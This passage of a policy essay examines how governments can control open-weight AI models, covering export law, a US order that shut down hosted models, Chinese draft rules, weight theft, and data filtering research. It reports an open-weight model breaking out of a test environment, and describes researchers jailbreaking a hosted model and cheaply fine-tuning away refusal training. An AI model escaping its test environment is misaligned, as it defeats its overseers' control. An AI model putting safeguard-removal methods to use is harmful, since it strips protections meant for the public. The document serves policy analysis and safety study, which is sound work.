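The closest precedents concern computer code. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to post his encryption program online. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a restriction on speech before it happens. The full court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, so it isn't binding. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

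Weights fit this reasoning less well. People write source code partly for other people to read, but a training run sets the weights, and nobody can read 405 billion numbers as an argument. But weights do contain information, and researchers publish them so that others can study a model and check their results. A court could accept either argument.

A court could also treat weights as speech and still allow regulation of what they do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. It accepted that code was speech but found that the order targeted the program's function. Under that approach, the government has to show an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and it must not restrict substantially more speech than necessary. A rule for models that can demonstrably carry out serious cyberattacks would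 have a reasonable chance of being upheld, and a better one than a rule for every model above a certain size, since many large models would pose no such danger.

Even a justified licensing system needs fair procedures. The Supreme Court set out the main ones in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that approved films before cinemas could show them. The Court required the board to decide within a short, fixed period. To stop a film, the board had to go to court and prove its case, and the court had to rule promptly. Other cases require clear standards, so that officials can't refuse a licence because they dislike the applicant.

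Under these rules, the government could not delay the publication of weights without a deadline. Officials might have 30 days to test a model, as under the June order, and the developer could then publish unless the government had sued. The law would have to specify the dangerous abilities and how officials measure them. A classified benchmark would make this harder, because a developer cannot easily dispute a score it isn't allowed to examine. A judge might have to review the evidence in private.

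Under ordinary export licensing, by contrast, the exporter must wait for an answer, and the Export Control Reform Act exempts most of the bureau's decisions from the usual court review. Anthropic's draft bill would require the Commerce Department to persuade a judge before suspending a model, which is closer to what *Freedman* requires. A general export control on publication would be the hardest for the government to defend, which may explain why the AI Diffusion Rule did not include one.

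### China's draft restrictions

No US rule can stop a company in China from publishing weights there, but the Chinese government can. Webster (2026) reasons in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing must have considered the risk acceptable, since it let DeepSeek, Z.AI and Moonshot publish their models, the last being Kimi K3.

Openness has served China well. Webster points out that it spreads Chinese technology through foreign companies' products and puts pressure on American competitors' prices. It also helps start-ups that lack the chips to serve many customers themselves, because the users supply the hardware. President Xi Jinping called for open source and openness in a July 2026 speech. Some observers took this as a commitment to open weights, but Webster notes that Xi also demanded security and controllability, and concludes that the government had not yet decided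 how to balance these demands with openness.

He doubts that fear of dissidents would lead to a crackdown, because the state already monitors online communication closely and the best models need very expensive hardware. He considers cyberattacks on Chinese interests a more plausible reason for one.

Two months later, in October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce took a step in that direction by proposing an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks or threaten military targets. Ding and Anderson, who reported on the draft for Bloomberg in November, add that language models deemed "world-leading" could also face restrictions on overseas deployment. A developer could comply with the ban by weakening a model's offensive abilities, but to avoid the restrictions on leading models, it would have to make the model worse or wait for better ones to appear.

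If the final rules treat posting weights on a public site as an export, they will restrict an act that the AI Diffusion Rule deliberately exempted. They could then slow the spread of open-weight models far more than any current US measure, because Chinese companies publish many of the best ones.

Companies have already become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and that Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model, although the Qwen family had been among the most downloaded open-weight models in the world.

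The draft may not have caused all of this. Alibaba was already keeping some of its best models closed before October, and a company that wants to charge for its flagship has a commercial reason to do so. In August, two months before the ministry's proposal, Z.AI published GLM-5.3 after carrying out security reviews and warning organisations about weaknesses in their systems. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said in November that models would become able to do real harm with their cyber abilities, and soon with their biological ones. Developers may have reached the same conclusion as the government on their own, or expected its rules.

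Removing offensive cyber material from the training data is a compromise between full publication and secrecy. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that it balances cost and effectiveness well but cannot eliminate the risk. Someone with the weights can also fine-tune the model on the missing material, which may undo the effect. That takes data and skill, so removing the material should deter more people than a refusal that users can simply train away.

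### The dispute over open weights

The industry letter of 24 July 2026 makes the economic case for publishing weights. A hospital or small manufacturer can adapt an open-weight model without paying to train one, keep its data on its own machines, and avoid depending on a supplier that might raise prices or withdraw the product. Competition between companies that run the same model also lowers prices. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* counted more than 70 companies as signatories in July, and a copy of the letter from August lists about 270 organisations. Many signatories have a financial interest in open weights. For example, Nvidia sells the chips, and Together AI charges customers to run the models. But OpenAI and Google, whose most valuable models are closed, also signed.

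The companies also make a security argument, and an attack that same month is good evidence for it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company's investigators first asked Claude Opus and Fable to help analyse the attack. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) quotes their complaint that the models' safeguards "treated reverse-engineering an exploit the same as launching one". The investigators switched to a compressed version of Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2, which gave them useful information about how the intrusion happened.

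The case shows that a closed model can fail a legitimate defender in an emergency. It is weaker evidence for publishing the most capable models, because GLM-5.2 was good enough for the task despite scoring well below Fable on general benchmarks. Developers could also give trusted defenders special access to closed models, as Anthropic does with Mythos Preview. But that would not help an organisation without such access when an attack began, and the developer would still decide whom to trust.

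Brookings also warns that a small group of closed developers would hold too much power and could shape regulation to keep out competitors. This argument gained some force in June, when Anthropic switched off two models for every customer worldwide after the Commerce Department's letter, because it could not check each user's nationality. The central control that makes a hosted model easy to govern also lets one company or government cut off every user, which nobody can do with a model that people have already downloaded.

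A developer's inability to cut off users is also an argument against publishing weights, because it prevents the developer from stopping misuse. Anthropic recently found that some accounts had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. CBS News explains that Anthropic could find and close these accounts partly because it runs the model itself. A developer usually could not detect the same activity if the model were running on someone else's computer.

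Anthropic did not sign the letter. A few days later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to the claim that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards, writing, "It seems at least as likely to me that the opposite will be true." He has called for mandatory government safety reviews of both open and closed models, according to The Straits Times. He does not want a blanket ban on open weights. His position deserves the same scrutiny as Nvidia's, because his company sells access to closed models and would benefit from restrictions on cheaper rivals.

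Both sides therefore reject a general ban, but they disagree about whether the government may refuse permission for a particular model. The letter's signatories oppose "premature restrictions", a phrase that leaves room for later ones. MacCarthy, who also thinks a general ban would be a terrible idea, argues that a mandatory review is ineffective unless a model that fails it becomes illegal. This is correct, because a review that always ends in publication gives officials information and perhaps time, but no control over whether the weights are released.

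A sensible review would assess what a release adds to the models people can already download. If the new model is no better at cyberattacks than several existing ones, blocking its release would bring the drawbacks of secrecy for little gain in safety. If it is far better, the case for blocking or delaying release is much stronger. The AI Diffusion Rule used a similar comparison of closed models with the best published one.

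If each of ten releases were only slightly more capable than the one before, a reviewer who compared each with its predecessor would approve them all, even if the tenth was dangerous. A fixed limit on the most dangerous abilities would prevent this. For models below the limit, delaying publication might be enough. Developers could use a few months to warn software companies about flaws, as Z.AI did on a smaller scale before it published GLM-5.3. Delays would work poorly if only one country required them, because developers elsewhere could publish comparable models in the meantime.

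### Theft of weights

All these controls assume that the developer decides whether the weights become public, but a thief can take that decision away. The thief may keep the file secret, which adds one unsupervised user, or post it online, which has the same effect as publication. Either way, the developer has not tested the model for release or removed its dangerous abilities. Licence requirements and the threat of a lawsuit are unlikely to deter a foreign intelligence service.

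Good security can make theft much slower, because weights files are large. The AI Diffusion Rule made use of this by requiring certain data centres to keep controlled weights on dedicated machines and to limit how fast data could leave through every connection to those machines. A connection fast enough for someone to extract the weights within six months could offer only a narrow, well-defined service, such as answering users' questions.

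Stealing a 405-gigabyte file like that of Llama 3.1 405B over six months requires a steady transfer rate of about 26 kilobytes a second, slower than early home broadband. A limit of one kilobyte a second would stretch the theft to almost 13 years, by which time the model would be worthless. Such a limit would not stop an employee from walking out with a hard disk, so the rule also required guards, background checks and a programme to detect insiders.

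These requirements disappeared with the rest of the rule. Developers still have commercial reasons to protect their weights, and those that sell the largest models in Europe have a security duty under the EU's AI Act. But a company bears only part of the harm if somebody uses its stolen model to attack a hospital or a power grid, so it will tend to spend less on security than the public would want. Stricter limits on publication would also make closed models more valuable to steal.

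## Why control is lost once weights are published

In the summer of 2026, the US government objected to two AI releases within six weeks. The first was a pair of models that Anthropic hosted, and a letter from the Commerce Department got both switched off worldwide the same evening. The second was Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot published on 27 July. Officials discussed sanctions and trade bans, but neither could have taken K3 away from people who had already downloaded it.

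### A letter that switched off two models

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable has strong safeguards and is meant for general use. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity.

On 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two of its models, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the order as an "is informed" letter, which notifies a single company that it now needs a licence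 for particular exports. The order applied to foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone and kept its other models online.

The department acted after it learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code that showed how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in the result, later tested other models. It said that several weaker ones could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration.

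On 26 June, a second letter allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. The department ended the order on 30 June, 18 days after issuing it (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change on X (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

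Fable came back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations with the main model and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic says it stops the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases, but it also interrupts harmless coding requests more often. When it blocks a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Users had no say in the change and could not keep the old version.

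The order's legal basis was doubtful. The letter cited a law on emerging technologies and a rule on military-intelligence users in a few countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown points out that nobody had used these grounds before to require a licence for every foreign person. A customer with employees in Canada sued.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether sending a prompt and receiving an answer exports anything. Under US rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export, but only if it releases the technology itself, and Fable's users never see the weights. The government could argue that users can extract a model's abilities from its answers through distillation. The essay considers this argument weak because the rules do not treat giving a foreigner a compiled program as such an export, even though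 an engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it.

According to the essay, giving a foreigner the weights themselves is probably an export, but once the developer publishes them, the exemption for published information removes most of the government's legal authority over the file. The government's legal authority over a hosted model is shakier, but its practical power is much greater because one company can switch the model off. Anthropic, for example, complied within hours even though it disputed the evidence.

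### The US response to Kimi K3

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July and published the weights 11 days later. Before the weights came out, US officials had accused the company of distilling an Anthropic model and threatened it with sanctions. An order to keep the weights private would still have worked then, but only the Chinese government could have enforced one.

*Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) describes K3 as the largest open-weight model so far, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Developers anywhere, including in the United States, may use, copy, modify and distribute it. Moonshot also published software that helps others run it efficiently. Alibaba's cloud unit said its own chips could run K3, and a computing platform based on Huawei chips had also been adapted to it. Denying people Nvidia chips would therefore not stop everyone from running the model.

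Senior officials spent weeks discussing what to do about Chinese open-weight models, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which relays reporting by the New York Times. They discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist, a ban on US cloud companies doing business with the developers, and which models federal agencies should be allowed to use.

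All of these measures could have hurt Moonshot. Sanctions could have cut off some of its income and investment, and a blacklist would have made it harder to buy American technology. But Moonshot cannot control downloaded copies of K3, because anyone who has the file can run it without the company's permission or a connection to its servers. Even if Moonshot had gone bankrupt in August, every downloaded copy would have worked as before.

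An order to the people who hold the copies would be more direct, but the government would have to find all of them. At one byte per weight, K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single large hard disk and takes a little over six hours to download at one gigabit per second. If 1,000 people have saved the file and the authorities find 990 of them, any of the remaining ten can put it back online. With a hosted model, shutting down 99% of the machines would leave 1% of the capacity, and the operator would still control it.

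The Berman Amendment might also have been an obstacle to sanctions. As Harvard Law Review explains, it stops the president from using emergency economic powers to control "informational materials". One litigant has argued that the amendment protects Fable's outputs. The argument is at least as strong for a weights file that anyone can download for free, though a court might reject both.

According to The Decoder, the administration backed down after protests from Silicon Valley and turned to making American models more competitive. In August, the administration told companies that its voluntary tests would not cover Chinese open-weight models. The Straits Times reports that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours.

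*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. The Commerce Department added seven companies to the list on 23 November. CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* names Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and an Alibaba subsidiary that had paid Megaspeed and others about $4.2 billion in advance for computing capacity. Alibaba calls its subsidiary's listing a mistake. News reports do not name Moonshot among the seven, and Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens* says the department's previous additions were in October 2025, so Moonshot apparently remained off the list.

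The November rule on renting computing power, described in MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, also targeted chips. According to Exame's *Chinesa Moonshot AI cancela acordo de US$ 150 milhões para acessar chips* (2026), Moonshot lost its Indonesian chip deal, though the company had not publicly confirmed this. The loss could delay or weaken Moonshot's next model, but it has no effect on K3's weights.

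Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* quotes its technology editor's view that you "can’t stop software at the border" and should strengthen your own defences instead. That is right about the files, but other restrictions can still be worthwhile because many people use open-weight models through companies, which governments can regulate.

A published model loses some influence as it ages, because most users switch when a better one appears. In a few years K3 will seem slow and clumsy. But an attacker doesn't need the best model. If K3 can break into a hospital's unpatched server today, it will still be able to in 2030 unless somebody fixes the server.

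### The powers a publisher gives up

The Fable order depended on Anthropic's ability to withdraw a model. A company that hosts a model can also update it, refuse individual requests, log what users do and ban users. Publishing the weights affects each of these powers differently.

| Power | What the host can do | What the developer can still do after publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing | Switch the model off for everyone | Close its own service, while other copies keep running |
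| Updating | Change the model or its safeguards for all users at once | Publish a new version, which users may ignore |
| Refusing | Screen every request and answer | Train the model to refuse, which users can reverse |
| Logging | Keep records and search them for misuse | Keep records of its own service only |
| Banning | Close accounts and reject new ones | Ban people from its own service, but not from using the weights |

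These powers are most useful together. Fable's users have to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days so that its staff can study attempts to get past the safeguards. If they find a new technique in the records, they can close the accounts involved and train a classifier to block it for everybody else. Anthropic admits that the data requirement hurts it with customers. A hospital or law firm may reasonably prefer a model that sends no records to anybody, and an attacker will prefer it for the same reason.

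Anthropic used several of these powers in response to the biological misuse of Claude. According to CBS News, it closed the accounts, reported them, and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. The ban could not erase answers the users had already received, and they may have tried again elsewhere, but they lost access to that model and the next attempt became harder.

In October, the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries, as Ding and Anderson report. If the hackers were using DeepSeek's own service, DeepSeek could have closed their accounts. If they had downloaded the model, DeepSeek could not have stopped them and probably would not have known. The number of countries is weak evidence of how much the model contributed, since hackers also attack organisations in many countries without AI.

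When developers of open-weight models find a fault after release, they most lack the power to update copies that people have already downloaded. Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute, though it did not try to attack other companies' websites. Researchers said the test showed that K3 lacked cybersecurity controls. Moonshot then reduced the offensive cyber abilities of a later model, K3.1 Pro. It could have replaced K3 with the new version for every user if it had offered K3 only on its own servers, but because it published the weights, anyone who wants the old abilities can keep the old file.

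Much of Fable's protection comes from classifiers, separate programs that run alongside the model. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them. Because Fable and Mythos share the same underlying model, publishing Fable's weights would give everyone much of what Anthropic now reserves for a few trusted partners.

A host can also release a model gradually. Mayer Brown reports that another developer agreed in June to offer new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The developer seems to have been OpenAI, since Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) write in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that the administration had also restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A developer can start a hosted release with 20 organisations and stop there if something goes wrong. It can also share weights privately with a small group, but once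 one partner leaks the file, the developer can no longer limit who has it.

Hosted models are not safe either. Anthropic says that perfect resistance to such attacks is probably impossible today, and it expects people eventually to find methods that unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. Banned customers can also return through new accounts. But the host has a chance to respond each time, so a method that works now may stop working.

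The powers also depend on customers staying with hosted models, and the Fable order gave some customers a reason to leave. The day after the shutdown, the Chinese developer Z.AI released GLM-5.2 with open weights and advertised it as a model that users could run anywhere without worrying about borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Graylin and Rosenwasser say the timing was no coincidence. The order could plausibly have influenced the advertising, but both models must have been nearly ready before it, because models can't be built that quickly.

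The shift towards Chinese open-weight models also began long before June. Graylin and Rosenwasser report their growth on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, from less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Singh's *Why Moonshot AI's launch has put Chinese startups in US crosshairs* gives a lower figure for businesses, at least 30% of usage every week since February. OpenRouter attracts people who like to compare models, so neither figure represents the whole market. Low prices explain much of the growth. Still, a government that shuts down hosted models without warning will push some users towards models it cannot shut down, so it should save that power for serious cases.

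### How cheaply safeguards come off

Near the end of training, after a model has acquired most of its knowledge, developers teach it to refuse dangerous requests. They show it examples of good refusals and reward it for giving them. This changes the model's behavior but leaves most of its knowledge in place. Further training can therefore remove the refusals without having to teach the model anything new.

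Experiments have shown for years that a published model's training to refuse harmful requests can be undone cheaply. In 2023, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish did this to Meta's Llama 2-Chat models on a single graphics processor for less than $200, far less than Meta had spent on that training. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, then refused only about 1% of the harmful requests in their tests, while its general abilities stayed about the same. These models are old, but anyone who has a newer model's weights can change them too.

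Most people who want a model without refusals can now download one that somebody else has modified. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) reports that hundreds of such versions of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, appeared after its release in August 2025. According to CBS News, Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under "abliterated", a common name for models with their refusals removed. Many of these will be duplicates or small models that could do little harm, so the number is better evidence of how easy they are to find than of how dangerous they are.

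Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards in open-weight models are "effectively meaningless". That is fair for determined users, because safeguards in published weights are default settings that anyone with the weights can change. The safeguards are still useful when a business runs the original version for its customers, since a built-in refusal will stop a curious teenager who has no access to the weights.

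A hosted model's safeguards can also be removed if customers are allowed to fine-tune it. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to undo the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than $0.20. But OpenAI could inspect the training examples, delete the altered model, close the account or withdraw the service. Once weights are published, any user can fine-tune the model without supervision.

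Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive this treatment. Some methods try to remove dangerous knowledge from the model after training, and others try to make the model resistant to later changes. These safeguards have mostly been fragile. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) re-examined published defences and found that small changes to the attack could defeat them. A defence that works against known attacks may fail against a new one, and the developer cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded.

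### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

Before pre-training, developers can also filter the data to remove, for example, detailed material on making pathogens more dangerous. An attacker would then have to find that material and train the model on it, which is harder than training it to stop refusing requests.

Training data can contain trillions of tokens, so nobody can read it all. Developers usually filter it in stages. A fast program first searches every document for specialist terms and passes most documents without further checks. A slower AI classifier then reads the flagged documents and decides which to remove, since some might be harmless, such as a newspaper article about a vaccine. A stricter filter removes more of the dangerous material but also more of the useful biology.

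#### The Deep Ignorance experiments

The best-known test of this approach is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues from the research group EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. They used all the data for one model and filtered out material related to biological threats for the others. Because the models were otherwise similar, the researchers could attribute differences to the filtering.

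The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on a test of dangerous knowledge, but about as well on tests of unrelated abilities. The dangerous-knowledge test used multiple-choice questions on biology that could be relevant to weapons, and left out questions that a model could answer by exploiting the wording. Filtering added less than 1% to the compute used for training.

The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the defences that developers add after training can withstand. This is a big improvement on safeguards that someone can remove for $200.

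The attack used little compute, though. Training a model of this size on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP by the 6ND rule, or just under nine hours on one H100 at 40% utilisation. That is about 1/1,800 of the compute used in the model's original training. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, the same attack would take about ten minutes on 750 H100s. A government or large company could easily afford much more compute.

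Finding the text is harder. Three hundred million tokens is about 225 million words, or more than 2,000 books of 100,000 words each, on a narrow and partly secret subject. A state weapons programme may have that much text, but it also has biologists, so it needs the model less. Filtering offers the most protection against individuals and small groups, who have neither the text nor the biologists.

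The experiment has two other limits. The models were tiny by 2026 standards (K3 has about 400 times as many parameters), and larger models may fill gaps in their knowledge by reasoning from related subjects. The questions also tested knowledge rather than the ability to make anything, so a low score suggests, but does not prove, that a model would be less helpful in a laboratory.

#### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

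Before OpenAI published gpt-oss, it tested how dangerous an attacker could make the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Eric Wallace, Olivia Watkins and colleagues trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating threats and let the model search the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on contests in which players break into purpose-built computer systems.

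Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's hosted model o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" risk level in both fields. gpt-oss may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it was not substantially more capable. OpenAI took these results as support for releasing the model.

OpenAI has more skill and compute than most attackers, so its failure to produce a dangerous model is reassuring. OpenAI had also filtered some hazardous biological material from the pre-training data, but the study doesn't show how much the filtering helped, because there was no unfiltered version of gpt-oss for comparison.

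Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss depended on a baseline that keeps changing and on the company's own internal rules, without outside oversight. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable tests. OpenAI also compared gpt-oss only with the models available at the time, and its conclusion holds only for the attacks it knew in 2025. People will be able to fine-tune gpt-oss with whatever methods and data exist in 2030. The developer of a hosted model could repeat the test every year and withdraw the model if it failed.

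#### More precise filters

Other researchers have since tried to make filtering more effective. In August 2025, Anthropic published an experiment in which filtering reduced a model's score on harmful knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. It did not noticeably harm the useful abilities that Anthropic tested. The small reduction suggests that filters are not all equally effective.

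Filtering out whole documents wastes useful material, because removing one dangerous paragraph from a long medical paper means discarding the entire paper. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Neil Rathi and Alec Radford instead filtered individual tokens. They tried to remove ordinary medical knowledge, a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, while preserving knowledge of related subjects such as biology.

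For the same reduction in medical ability, filtering tokens preserved more of the models' useful knowledge than filtering documents did. Token filtering also worked better on larger models. The largest filtered model was about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. This partly addresses the worry that larger models will infer what the filter removed, though the largest models in the experiment were far smaller than K3. Medicine also differs from weapons research, where a few crucial facts may matter more than general familiarity with the subject.

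*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov et al., 2025) describes a training method designed to tolerate the mistakes that any filter makes. The method trains on the suspicious text but steers what the model learns from it into a reserved group of weights, which the developer sets to zero before releasing the model. What the model learns from dangerous text that the filter missed also tends to end up in those weights, so the method handles wrong labels better than ordinary filtering does. Restoring the lost knowledge took seven times as many training steps as it did after a common method for removing knowledge from a finished model. These models were also small, and a developer would have to trust that no dangerous knowledge remained in the other weights.

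### What filtering cannot remove

A filter removes information from the training data, but it can't stop a user from supplying that information later. A model that can read unfamiliar documents can also read a laboratory protocol, whether a user supplies it or the model finds it through web search. *Deep Ignorance* found that filtered models could use the missing biological material to answer questions when it was in the prompt. Adding another defence after training helped against this, but not when the supplied text was combined with fine-tuning.

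A hosted model can refuse to discuss a document that a user pastes into it, and the host can log the attempt. With a downloaded model, the remaining barrier is that the user must find and recognise the right document. This still offers some protection, because a novice who could have got the crucial step from an unfiltered model may not know that the step exists.

Filtering training data suits biology better than cybersecurity because some dangerous biological knowledge is specialised enough to separate from the rest. A language model can write letters and correct code without knowing much virology, but attacking computers draws on the same skills as programming them. Someone who can find bugs that crash a program can often find ones that let an intruder in, and removing all code from the training data would eliminate one of the main reasons people pay for AI.

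The dispute over Fable shows how hard it is to draw this line. According to Anthropic, the technique that prompted the government's order was essentially to ask the model to read a piece of software and fix its flaws. Programmers ask for this every day. Anthropic's new classifier blocks some harmless versions of that request, even though it has access to the conversation. A training-data filter has less information, because it must classify a page of text years before anyone knows how the finished model will be used.

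Developers can still remove the most plainly offensive material, such as working attack code, from the training data. But Ding and Anderson report that the recent Chinese models with reduced offensive abilities also have stronger defensive ones. This combination is somewhat suspect, because a model that has become better at finding flaws in order to fix them still has most of what it needs to find flaws for an attack. Reasoning and planning are even harder to filter out, because they do not come from any identifiable part of the data.

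Distillation could also undo some of the filtering. If Anthropic is right that dangerous abilities can pass to a model through answers on other subjects, a developer who carefully filters its pre-training data could still restore some of those abilities by post-training on answers from a stronger model whose data was not filtered.

Finally, a developer has to decide on filtering before it starts the most expensive part of training. It cannot apply filtering to a finished model without retraining, and it can do nothing about copies of K3 or any other model that people have already downloaded. Filtering also makes a model less useful to vaccine researchers and others with good reasons to ask, so a developer that filters thoroughly risks losing them to one that doesn't. A host can avoid much of this loss by giving approved laboratories a version with more knowledge, as Anthropic does for cybersecurity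 with Mythos. But a developer that publishes weights has to choose one level of knowledge for everyone who downloads them.

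## What hosts, deployers and users can still be made to do

Nobody can recall a model's weights once a developer has published them, but a government can still give orders to the people and companies that handle the copies. An order to a repository affects everyone who has not yet downloaded the file. An order to a company that serves the model affects all its customers, while prosecuting a user affects only that person.

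### Repositories

A repository can delete a model, label it, check it for malicious code or restrict who downloads it. Hugging Face lets publishers require people to give contact details, accept conditions or wait for approval before downloading a file. The publisher knows who downloaded the model but can't control what they do with it. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers who had applied for them. Within about a week, somebody had posted the weights on the forum 4chan.

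The best evidence on deletions comes from image generators. Many of the files involved are LoRA adapters, small add-ons that change what a large base model produces. Someone with a few photographs of a person can train an adapter to generate that person's likeness. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found that 80% of the "Celebrity" models on Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, were tagged as adapters.

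Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) had found that 33,804 of the 221,304 files it surveyed on the site, about 15%, imitated real people. After the ban, about 5,000 deepfake models reappeared on Hugging Face, even though its rules prohibit sexual material made without a person's consent. If the two counts are comparable, roughly one model in seven moved there. Others may have gone to smaller sites or stayed on people's own disks, where casual users would have more trouble finding them.

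Some sites exist partly to get around such bans. Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, counted 23,947 image models on eight sites that were advertised by their publishers for purposes that at least one major site prohibits or restricts. About 41% of the models had copies on more than one site. On 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened an earlier set of rules, a large number of these models appeared on CivArchive, which has no content policy and mostly links to files stored elsewhere. About 12% of the models were still available through CivArchive after their original sites had banned them.

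These figures measure how well sites enforce their own rules, not how much crime occurs. Three quarters of the models produce sexual content, much of which is legal in many countries, and the study counts each copy as a separate model. Sites could share digital fingerprints of banned files, but changing a single weight changes an exact fingerprint.

Hugging Face can do more on Spaces, the part of its site where people run models online without downloading them. In June 2026 the European non-profit AI Forensics tested nine popular image-editing Spaces with an AI-generated picture of a woman. Seven undressed her on request, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*. The group also set up its own Space, which collected requests without producing images. In a week it received 1,081 requests, of which 73% were sexual. About 50 of those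 targeted a minor.

Only 3% of the Hugging Face Spaces that AI Forensics audited moderated their output at all. IBTimes UK's *Hugging Face Exposed as Hub for AI Deepfake Nudes* reports that Hugging Face leaves safeguards to each Space's developers, and that the researchers want the platform to screen requests and images. This is reasonable because Hugging Face hosts the service, but screening wouldn't affect anyone who downloads the same model and runs it on their own computer.

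France's High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the matter to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom, and Pharos, a police service for reporting illegal content (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*). Hugging Face has offices and paying customers in Europe and the United States, so it has good reason to obey a lawful order from either.

Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face gives the US government more influence over the site. The Next Web's *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (2026) reports that Nvidia announced the purchase in September and promised to leave the site open. Nvidia needs US licences for many of its exports. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive in November after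 scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, the company in the chip-diversion case. Nvidia will therefore be reluctant to defy Washington over a takedown. But it also benefits when people download open-weight models, because many of those people then need chips. Even if Nvidia removed a Chinese model from Hugging Face, Alibaba's ModelScope could continue to offer it.

### Serving companies and Kimi K3

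A company that hosts a published model has most of the powers over its own customers that the developer gave up by publishing it. A government can order the host to use those powers without the developer's help. Such an order matters more for a very large model, because fewer customers can run one themselves.

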